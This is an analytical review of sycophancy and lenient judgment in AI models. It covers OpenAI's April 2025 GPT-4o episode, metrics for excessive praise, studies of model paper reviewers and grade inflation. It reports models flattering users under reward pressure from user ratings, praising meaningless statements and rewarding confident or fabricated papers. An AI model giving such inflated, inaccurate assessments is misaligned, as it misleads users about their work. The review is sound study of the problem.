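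Ratings from ChatGPT's users contributed to the best-known failure of this kind. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Over the weekend, it became clear that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

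OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

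Adding users' ratings to the reward can push a model towards praise even if the primary signal still favours candour. Suppose the primary signal scores candour 0.5 higher than praise, while users' ratings score praise 1.0 higher than candour. If the primary signal has a weight of 80% and the ratings have 20%, candour scores higher overall by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. With weights of 60% and 40%, praise scores higher by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so optimisation pushes the model towards praise. Teachers whose careers depend on their students' ratings face a similar pressure to praise.

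OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and it generally scored well on the company's standard tests. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. GPT-4o remained available in some form until February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it still scored highest for sycophancy among the company's models.

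### Measuring excessive praise

Most research on sycophancy, including that of Shapira and colleagues, concerns agreement. A critic can disagree with an author's argument and still call it brilliant, so praise needs its own measure. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called SyPr, which compares the amount of praise in a response with the amount the user's contribution warrants.

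A model first labels each sentence of the response as praise or not, and scores how strong any praise is. It separates praise for the person, for their effort or process, and for the result. Adding up the scores for one type gives the observed praise P. The warranted praise W is

W = α / (1 + exp(−(c + k(V − E))))

V is the quality of the user's contribution and E is the quality one would expect from that user, both between 0 and 1. The warranted praise, W, rises as V exceeds E but never goes above α. Excess praise is the praise in the response, P, minus W, or zero if P is less than W. The SyPr score is a weighted sum of the excess for the three types. The researchers estimated the weights and the constants α, c and k from 1,000 responses in which they had marked excessive praise themselves.

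A five-year-old and an engineer who solve the same simple sum have the same V but a different E, so warm congratulations may be appropriate for the child and excessive for the engineer.

On responses held back for testing, SyPr distinguished those the researchers had marked as excessive from the rest with an AUROC of 0.92. Its AUROC was 0.84 against the judgments of two experienced schoolteachers who knew nothing about the formula. GPT-5.4, asked directly to judge sycophancy, had an AUROC of 0.70 in both tests.

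The researchers then applied SyPr to four models. In half the cases, the model saw only the user's contribution, and in the other half the user added "What do you think?"

| Model | Excessive praise, all responses | Contribution only | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
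| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

Asking for an opinion increased excessive praise in every model. This matters for feedback on writing because a request for feedback is a request for an opinion. GPT-5.4's overall figure should be midway between its other two, at about 11%, so at least one of the three is probably wrong.

Rates of excessive praise differed far more between subjects than between models. When users offered moral reasoning, Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses, 53.9% of GPT-5.4's and 67.7% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. For Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 1.3% in economics and 0.3% in chemistry, where the questions had known answers. When the researchers marked responses themselves, they found the same contrast but a rate of only 29.6% for Sonnet 4.6 in moral reasoning, so the exact rates depend on the method. The models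 also praised deliberately meaningless statements. For example, Sonnet 4.6 described "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" as having a "poetic, contemplative quality."

Praise for insight, such as calling a remark nuanced or original, was the most common kind and accounted for the largest share of the excess. The study didn't include fiction or research papers. But critics of fiction look for originality and nuance, and no answer key can show that a story lacks them, so stories probably resemble the moral reasoning more than the chemistry. Theorem 1 may explain the contrast between moral reasoning and chemistry. A model that assigns a high probability to a chemistry answer being wrong rarely praises it before optimisation, so there is little praise for optimisation to amplify.

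Praise also varied much less than it should have. When the researchers sorted GPT-5.4's responses into ten groups by warranted praise, the average warranted amount rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, while observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. These figures imply compression with a b of about 0.18, but the true value may be considerably higher. Once warranted praise exceeds observed praise, the excess is zero however large the warranted amount is, so the researchers' markings are little help in determining whether the top value should be 8 or 3. The bottom of the range is more informative, because responses there contained about ten times as much praise as was warranted.

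GPT-5.4 was no more lenient than human reviewers when Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had it score conference papers. How strictly it judges a stranger's manuscript is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a user's own ideas. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test the same contributions with and without the user claiming them as their own, so the difference could also come from the subject matter or from the model being asked for a score.

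### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. An early 2025 update asked models to act like a "firm sounding board" for users' ideas and not "a sponge that doles out praise", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode*. This rule did not prevent the GPT-4o episode a few months later. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, cites the episode as an example of the gap between what the documents specify and how models behave.

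The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules and organised the document around five values, including honesty and support for people's own decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails its users where they most need its abilities. In the same passage, OpenAI asks the model to consider how users might respond to information they have overlooked, which for an author could be a flaw in the plot. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use don't yet fully follow the document.

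Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as a detailed statement of the company's intentions that plays a crucial role in training. A related Anthropic text known as the "soul document", published in extract by wphillipmoore (2026), asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". It also treats deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as dishonest. By that standard, a critique that hides a story's main weakness among minor suggestions would fail even if every sentence in it were true.

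Anthropic has measured sycophancy in real conversations about personal decisions, though not about writing. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and selected those in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier then checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, spoke frankly and praised people's ideas in proportion to their merit. Anthropic, as quoted by Willison (2026), found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, which are again subjects with no agreed correct answers.

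Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and Anthropic reports improvements in other subjects. But a drop in praise doesn't show that a model has become better at telling which work deserves it. In Guo's tests, Opus 5.5 gave harsher scores but ranked the papers in much the same order.

### Warranted encouragement and the people concerned

One objection is that encouragement can be good for people. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite psychological studies in which praise increased motivation and persistence, and others in which it undermined them. They did not measure the effects of praise on users, and they accept that norms differ between cultures and settings. The two schoolteachers agreed only moderately about which praise was excessive.

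SyPr allows for some encouragement by making warranted praise depend on what one would expect from the user. That may be right for teaching, but it means a reader can't tell from praise alone which of two works is better. Suppose a child writes a story of quality 0.5 when one would expect 0.2, and a novelist writes one of quality 0.8 when one would expect 0.9. The child's story is weaker but warrants more praise. A critic who wants to encourage the child and also be discriminating has to do these separately, for instance by praising the child's progress and then naming the story's biggest problem.

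Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) raise another objection in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. They reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that none of the studies in their sample measured how people perceive the behaviour. They argue that sycophancy implies an attempt to win someone's approval, so researchers who haven't asked people how they perceive the behaviour should use a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias". This criticism applies to the 2023 feedback experiment because its judge was GPT-4. Vennemeyer and colleagues used human judges, but these were observers assessing praise addressed to invented users.

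The objection applies more to the word "sycophancy" than to the finding. If an assistant changes its assessment of a poem because the user claims to like it, the assessment becomes less reliable, whether or not the user feels flattered. Asking the recipients might not expose the problem. Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which participants found sycophantic responses more trustworthy and were more likely to want to use the same AI again. If authors react the same way to praise for their manuscripts, they will keep rewarding it in their ratings.

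## Which weaknesses model reviewers find and which they miss

Models may also praise weak work because they haven't noticed its flaws. Removing the reward for flattery would not fix this.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, looked for signs of this in reviews of 1,683 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS. They chose papers on which the human reviewers largely agreed and used the scores to sort them into good, borderline and weak. GPT-4o and four other models then reviewed the same papers. A program counted the scientific entities in each section of each review, meaning mentions of particular tasks, methods, metrics and materials. The averages for ICLR 2025 were:

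| Section of the review | Good papers | Borderline papers | Weak papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses, human reviewers | 9.1 | 11.2 | 13.7 |
| Weaknesses, GPT-4o | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Strengths, human reviewers | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Strengths, GPT-4o | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

GPT-4o's weaknesses sections contained 59% fewer entities than the human ones for good papers and 71% fewer for weak papers. The human sections contained 50% more entities for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o's contained 5.7% more. In human reviews, the weaknesses section held 60% of all entities listed under strengths and weaknesses for good papers and 80% for weak ones. In GPT-4o's reviews, it held 35% for both, so readers could not use the balance between the two sections to tell good papers from weak ones.

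Counting entities measures how much technical detail a criticism contains, not how serious it is. "There is no control group" contains few technical terms but could be reason enough to reject a paper. The human reviewers also had an advantage, because their own scores determined which papers counted as weak, and people who give a low score usually write more to justify it. But this advantage doesn't explain why GPT-4o's counts varied so little, and the researchers report similar trends for the other four models. All five models are now old, and each received only one kind of prompt.

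*PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,000 reviews by five models with the human reviews of the same 1,000 papers. The models frequently overlooked weaknesses that the human reviewers had noted. They varied widely in how often they referred to a specific figure, table, equation or section. DeepSeek-V3 did so 0.8 times per review on average, GPT-5 2.5 times and a small Qwen model 5.0 times, compared with 2.3 times for human reviewers. GPT-5 discussed mathematical content in 76% of its reviews, compared with 43% of human reviews, although its reviews were almost three times as long. These counts don't measure whether reviewers checked the equations they mentioned.

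### Contradictions within a paper

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested whether models check a paper's claims against each other. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026. Most of the errors made a paper contradict itself. For example, an abstract might claim a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results section still gave 2.25. Finding such an error takes careful reading but little specialist knowledge. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral Large, found only 12.1% of the errors.

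Detection depended heavily on the type of error. Given only the text, Pixtral found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, while Qwen found 28%. Neither model noticed any of the reversed trends, such as a paper altered to say that accuracy fell with depth when its tables showed a rise. Adding the figures made both models worse at finding errors and raised the scores Qwen gave by 0.5 to 0.9 points. When the models received no figures, half of their reviews described figures anyway.

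Alharbi then told the models to check the numbers in the abstract against the tables and the descriptions of figures against the images. Detection rose to 22.2%, so the models could recognise some of the contradictions they had missed, but had not looked for them. The experiment can't show whether they missed the other 78% of the errors because they didn't look or because they didn't understand.

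No human reviewers read the altered papers, so the 12.1% can't be compared with a human rate. People would probably have missed many of the errors too, since the human reviewers in *PRISM* missed most of the serious flaws. A wrong number in an abstract is a smaller fault than a badly designed experiment, so a reviewer could miss it and still rank the paper correctly. But these two models did not rank papers well. On the unaltered submissions, their average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers, while the human averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances.

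### Clarity and reproducibility

Models also criticise different things than people do. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review 898 ICLR and NeurIPS papers and sorted every criticism by topic. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity (writing, organisation and flow of argument) than human reviewers did. The share was 15 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 and 20 points lower for GPT-5 mini. Several models commented more than humans on reproducibility, or whether a paper gives enough detail for others to repeat the work. GPT-5 mini's share was 10 points higher.

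GPT-5.4 gave the ICLR papers lower scores than the human reviewers did, so general leniency doesn't explain why so few of its criticisms concern writing. Length may explain part of it. The models' reviews averaged between 194 and 516 words, compared with 155 for people. If a person makes four criticisms and a model makes ten, and each includes one about clarity, that criticism is 25% of the person's total but only 10% of the model's. An author could still overlook it more easily among nine others. The prompt may also have contributed, because it listed reproducibility among the topics to assess. A human reviewer without such a list might not have thought it worth raising.

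### Taking a paper at its word

Some weaknesses do not appear anywhere in a paper. Authors usually present their topic as important and their results as a contribution to it, so a model that relies on the paper's own account of its importance has little basis for a low score. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as one explanation for why models rarely give them.

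One study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 58 journal articles from the Information School at the University of Sheffield. Experts in the department had already rated the articles to help choose work for the UK's national research assessment, which uses a four-point scale. Each model scored every article 30 times. Gemini gave a score of 3 in 95.2% of its runs when it was given the articles as PDFs. When the two OpenAI models were given the full text, no article's average score was below 2.89.

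Two of the researchers then compared the human and model reviews of 15 articles. In one case, the department's review concluded that the results might be useful where the authors had done the study but were unlikely to matter elsewhere. Gemini also mentioned the limited sample size and generality, but still wrote that the study "demonstrates international excellence in addressing a crucial issue". Authors rarely admit that their findings are of only local interest, so a model that relies on the paper has almost no evidence for that conclusion, while an expert can reach it from knowing the field.

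The models' scores correlated moderately with the department's ratings, and about as well when the models saw only the title and abstract as when they saw the whole article. This is consistent with the hypothesis, since authors use the abstract to summarise why their work matters. But the researchers also suggest that models may lose track of relevant passages in long documents, or that an abstract may summarise merits that a journal's reviewers have already confirmed. Models may also give high scores as encouragement, because they often help authors improve their work. The sample was small and contained few poor articles on which to test the hypothesis, because staff had submitted what they considered their best work.

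GPT-4o's summaries of conference papers also stayed close to the authors' accounts. In data from Li, Xiao and colleagues, human summaries mentioned 38 to 48 scientific entities from outside the paper for every 100 from within it, depending on the conference and year, while GPT-4o's mentioned 23 to 27.

Experiments that change only a paper's wording test the hypothesis more directly. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, edited a paper's abstract and conclusion to add a sentence exaggerating its contribution. GPT-4o's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.4 out of 100. This is very weak evidence, because the researchers used one paper and scored each version five times. The scores for the exaggerated version ranged from 85 to 92, and two were no higher than the original's lowest score.

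Other experiments also found that model reviewers favor confident wording. *When AI reviews science* (2026) reports that rewriting a paper's key claims in cautious language lowered model scores by 0.39 points on average, with a similar effect on top papers and rejected ones. *Style over Substance?* tested rewrites that preserved the scientific content and found that model reviewers substantially preferred the confident versions. The change in wording often changed the decision between rejection and acceptance.

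Like feedback that shifts with a user's attitude, this penalty for hedging makes scores less discriminating because authors differ in how much they hedge. The harm is greater if careful researchers hedge more than careless ones, because the model then lowers scores for a habit associated with good work.

Authors can also exploit this preference. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), a position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that asking a model to rewrite a paper can significantly raise its scores from model reviewers through changes of style alone, a practice it calls "paper laundering". Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *LLM-REVal*, with DeepSeek-R1 as the reviewer. After a model polished 40% of the text of human-written papers, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the pass mark of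 6.

*LLM-REVal* also compared 100 human-written papers with model-written papers on the same topics. To save time, the system that wrote the latter predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. The model-written papers had an average score of 6.21, compared with 5.94 for the human-written ones, and 78% of them passed, compared with 49%. Human judges then compared the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper had the largest lead. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the model-written one in 33.3%.

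People can't always spot invented results from the text either, so the model's preference for these papers is more worrying than its failure to spot them. But the 15 pairs were the most extreme ones, and the model and the judges may have agreed more often on the rest. *LLM-REVal* also found that human-written papers scored lower the more negative words their abstracts contained, for instance in work on bias or risk. Model-written papers on such subjects kept a positive tone, and their scores rose with the number of negative words. The reviewer may have been responding partly to how the authors framed their subject.

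### Scientists' ratings of individual criticisms

The most favourable evidence for model reviewers comes from studies that judge their criticisms one at a time. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. *Nature* and its sister journals had published all the papers along with their human reviews. Three models reviewed the preprints, working as agents that could open files, run code and search the web over many steps. The researchers blocked the publisher's websites so that the agents couldn't find the published reviews.

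The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They first decided whether each criticism was correct, then rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2. For those with any significance, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism counted as "fully positive" if it was correct, had the highest significance and came with enough evidence. For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewers.

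| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but its correct criticisms were more often important. It scored significantly higher than the best human reviewer on the combined measure (p = 0.009), while the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer. The scientists judged GPT-5.2's whole review to be at least as good as the best human reviewer's in 48.6% of cases.

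The combined measure favours short reviews. The agents could make at most five criticisms per paper and averaged 4.2, whereas the average human review contained 8.8. A reviewer limited to five criticisms will tend to leave out the trivial ones, which raises the share that are significant, although Kim and colleagues call the cap a stricter bar for the models. The best human reviewers' criticisms received 544 fully positive ratings, and GPT-5.2's received 259. An author would have got about twice as many excellent criticisms from the best human reviewer, along with many more that were less useful.

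The ratings of significance are also uncertain. Two scientists rated the same criticisms for 27 of the papers, and they agreed on significance only 60% of the time, compared with 86% for correctness.

Most of the models' incorrect criticisms occurred because the models didn't know a subfield's normal methods, lost track of material in long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerated minor problems. Exaggeration can hurt discrimination as much as the leniency of older models, because a review that describes a small omission in a strong paper as a serious flaw will read like a review of a weak paper.

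### Overlap between model reviews

The models in the 45-scientist study made the same criticisms as each other more often than the human reviewers did. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. About 21% of the pairs from two models made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two people. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the criticisms matched and corrected for its estimated error rate.

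Differences in the number of criticisms per review exaggerate this gap. Two reviewers who share a fifth of their criticisms will match on 4% of the possible pairs of criticisms if each makes five, but on only 2% if each makes ten. The models made about half as many criticisms as the human reviewers, so after adjusting for this, their overlap was probably closer to three times the human level than to six or seven times.

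A single model made 27% of the criticisms that a human reviewer made, about the same share as a second human reviewer did. Together, the three models commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46% of the same criticisms. Twenty-six percent of the models' criticisms were points that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct.

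*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared human and model reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions and found a "hivemind effect": model reviews were too similar to each other, both within and across papers. Agreement on the same paper could mean that several models had found its main flaw. Similarity across papers is worse for discrimination, because criticisms that fit almost any paper can't show which one is better.

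### The AAAI-26 pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26). Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled model review alongside at least two human reviews. The model reviews contained no scores or recommendations. They took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar each.

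The system used separate prompts to look for problems in a paper's framing of its question, presentation, experiments, technical correctness and significance. The model could search for earlier work and run code to check mathematics. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Model reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They did worse on the other three criteria, with respondents thinking them more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and slightly more likely to contain errors or unhelpful suggestions.

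Overall, 54% of respondents found the model reviews useful and 20% did not. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the model had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% reported that it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

The ratings of human and model reviews aren't fully comparable, because people chose whether to respond and different groups rated the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about model reviews. They also had a reason to resent the human reviews, which came with scores that could get their papers rejected, while the model reviews had no scores. Committee members, who had less at stake, showed a weaker preference for the model reviews. Biswas and colleagues also designed the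 system they were evaluating.

The team tested the system separately on SPECS, a benchmark of 783 flaws that a model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. Another model judged whether each review identified the planted flaw. The team compared the full system with a single prompt asking for a review.

| Type of planted flaw | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
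| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments and evaluation | 52% | 75% |
| Technical correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance and relation to earlier work | 26% | 45% |
| All types | 43% | 64% |

The full system found more flaws of every type, but it still missed over a third of them. These figures cover only the planted flaws, so they don't measure how many false or trivial criticisms the system made for each flaw it found, and a system that criticized everything would score well.

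### Why the findings differ

These studies disagree partly because the researchers used the models differently. The discouraging results mostly come from a single prompt, often with no tools. In SPECS, working in stages raised detection from 43% to 64%. Even Alharbi's instruction to check the numbers and figures nearly doubled detection. A study that uses one prompt to get a review therefore probably underestimates what the same model could find.

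The models also differ in age. GPT-4o produced the flat lists of weaknesses, while the 45 scientists assessed agents running on the newer GPT-5.2 and its competitors. The agents had both newer models and better tools, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed. Like older models, GPT-5.4 devoted a much smaller share of its criticisms to clarity than people did.

The favourable studies of better tools and newer models don't show whether model reviews distinguish strong papers from weak ones. Kim and colleagues assessed whether each criticism was correct, important and well supported. All the papers they used were later published in *Nature* or its sister journals, so the study had no rejected work for comparison. The AAAI survey measured whether respondents found the reviews useful, and the reviews had no scores to compare with the conference's decisions. An agent that finds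 four important problems in every paper would do very well in both studies, even if its reviews of strong and weak papers looked the same.

To separate strong papers from weak ones, a reviewer also has to judge how much each problem matters. The most common complaint in the written comments on the AAAI pilot was poor judgment of novelty, significance and impact, and nitpicking was also common. On SPECS, the system missed flaws in a paper's significance more often than any other type. The stage that looked for these flaws found 53% of them, but some were then left out, and the finished reviews mentioned only 45%.

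## What grade inflation shows about lenient grading

A grader can see that one piece of work is better than another and still give both the same mark. American universities have a long record of this. *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025) reports that A's made up 24% of all grades at the college in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. The chance that two grades picked at random are both A's rose from about 6% to 36% over those twenty years.

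Claybaugh, Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, surveyed teaching staff about the rise in grades. About half said they could not give the grades students had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty. Prize committees sometimes use confidential letters to learn which of the many students with A's stood out. Teachers evidently know more about the differences between students than their grades show.

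### Who gains and who pays

Higher grades help teachers as well as students. Students choose courses partly by their expected grades, and a course with good enrolment brings paid teaching for graduate students and sometimes new posts for the department. A lenient teacher also has fewer disputes over marks.

Lenient grading mostly harms people other than the grader. Employers and admissions committees learn less from each A, and the strongest students lose a way to distinguish themselves. One law school dean told Harvard that its grades were "almost useless". A single teacher who became stricter would lose students without noticeably changing what a Harvard A means, so nobody has much reason to be the first to do it.

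Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, set out a similar problem as a mathematical model of an online labour market, where employers rate the freelancers they hire. Suppose half the freelancers are strong and succeed at 80% of jobs, while the other half are weak and succeed at 20%. Employers always rate a success as good, but they may rate a failure as good too. The next employer sees only the latest rating and pays according to the chance of success that it implies:

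| Share of failures rated bad | Chance of success after a good rating | Chance of success after a bad rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| Half | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
| Almost none | 50% | 32% | 18 points |

A freelancer earns less after a bad rating than after a good one. The more a bad rating hurts the freelancer, the more the employer who gave it suffers, through complaints or guilt. An employer will lie and give bad work a good rating if this discomfort would outweigh the satisfaction of telling the truth. When almost all employers lie, a good rating carries little information, and freelancers who did their jobs well get paid as if they were average.

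In this model, a bad rating does less damage as lying spreads, so employers have less reason to lie. Filippas and colleagues argue that the reverse happens on a real five-star scale, which a model with only two ratings can't capture. As the average rises, a four-star rating goes from respectable to damaging, so employers who don't want to do damage have to give five.

### Public and private ratings

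In the market that Filippas and colleagues studied, the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars between 2007 and 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. To check whether the freelancers had improved, the researchers trained a program on early reviews to predict the stars from the employer's written comments. By 2016, the program predicted an average of 4.25 stars, while the actual average was 4.86. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the rise was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

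The platform also asked employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave 4 or more stars in public. From June 2014, the private question used a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same jobs rose slightly.

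In March 2015, the platform began to publish each freelancer's average private score, updating it only after every five new ratings so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which rating. The private scores started rising immediately, although the tone of the written comments changed little. Freelancers couldn't easily retaliate against a particular employer, so Filippas and colleagues attribute much of the rise to employers' reluctance to harm freelancers. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that freelancers told employers the private scores now mattered and asked for higher ones.

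### Limits at Wellesley and Princeton

In autumn 2004, Wellesley, a women's college near Boston, capped the average grade at 3.33 (a B+, where an A is 4) in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students. A professor with an unusually strong class could exceed the cap by explaining why in a letter to the administration.

*The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compares the change in grades in departments that had to become stricter with the change in economics and most science departments, which already graded below Wellesley's grade limit. It uses about 104,000 grades from 1998 to 2008. The policy lowered grades in the affected departments by 0.17 points. Straight A's had made up about 29% of grades there, and a student's chance of getting one fell by 14 percentage points. Most of the lost A's became B's,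 and very low grades stayed as rare as before.

Grades also seem to have become more discriminating. They fell by about 0.3 points for students who entered with the lowest verbal or quantitative test scores, nearly twice the average fall, so the gap between them and better-prepared students widened. Grades fell by 0.36 points for Black students. Butcher and colleagues suggest that compressed grades had been hiding existing differences, and that revealing them would help the college direct academic support to those who need it. They add that the wider gaps would be less welcome if pressure over grades made some students perform worse.

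The affected departments lost students because of their stricter grades. Relative to the other departments, their enrolments in the courses covered by the limit fell by about 19% and their number of majors by about 30%. These figures overstate the loss, because a student who moves from an affected department to an unaffected one lowers the first department's count and raises the second's. Enrolment in advanced courses, which the limit did not cover, did not change significantly.

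Princeton set a target for whole departments. In April 2004, the faculty agreed that, over time, each department should give A-range grades (A+, A and A−) to no more than 35% of coursework and 55% of juniors' and seniors' independent work (Eisgruber, 2013, *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies*). The share of A-range grades fell from 46% in the year before the policy to 41% in its first year, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2005). It then stopped falling, and was 41.8% in 2010–13, as reported in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Fresh Look at Grading*.

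Princeton's faculty abolished the targets in October 2014. A committee had concluded that people too often mistook them for quotas and that students felt they were "competing for a limited resource of A grades" (Princeton, 2014). Many believed that only 35% of each class could get an A, which was never the rule. The committee found no harm to graduates' chances of getting jobs or graduate school places. Wellesley later dropped its limit too, and Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades* cites worries about stress and perceived quotas at both schools.

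Since 2014, Princeton's departments have set their own grading standards. *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* (Cipriano, 2026) reports that two-thirds of course grades are now in the A range. Clarence Rowley, the engineering professor who chaired the 2014 committee, told Cipriano that it may have been "overly optimistic" to leave the standards to departments. According to Princeton's latest grading report, some teachers now use the A+ to mark the best students in a class, even though the rules reserve it for exceptional work.

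Not everyone at Princeton accepts that this is inflation. Smita Brunnermeier, who teaches economics there, told Cipriano that students have far more resources than a decade ago and hand in better work. Princeton had no unaffected departments for comparison, so its figures can't show how much of the rise comes from leniency. The Wellesley study is much stronger evidence that a limit changes how teachers grade.

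### Student evaluations and later learning

Many teachers believe that students punish strict grading in their course evaluations. At Harvard, these evaluations became compulsory in 2008, and staff without permanent posts worry that they will lose jobs because of low scores. Claybaugh reports that evaluation scores are only weakly related to grades and not related to workload. But the belief can affect how teachers grade even if it is wrong.

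A correlation between grades and student evaluations is hard to interpret because good teaching can raise both. Wellesley's rule lowered grades for reasons unrelated to teaching quality. Professors' average ratings in the affected departments then fell by 0.11 points from 3.41 on a four-point scale. The share of students who strongly recommended their professor fell by 5 percentage points from about 61%, and the share who advised against the professor rose from about 5% to 7%. Students seem to penalise stricter grading slightly, though some of them may have been objecting to the policy.

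High evaluations aren't good evidence of learning either. Butcher and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari of university students randomly assigned to compulsory classes. Students who rated their professors more highly tended to do worse in later courses.

Another randomised comparison, *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021), studied first-semester students at the US Naval Academy, whom the academy had randomly assigned to instructors. Each student received a score on a common exam, which a committee marked, and a grade from the instructor. Instructors who raised exam scores also improved their students' results in the next course, but those who gave higher grades tended to make those results worse.

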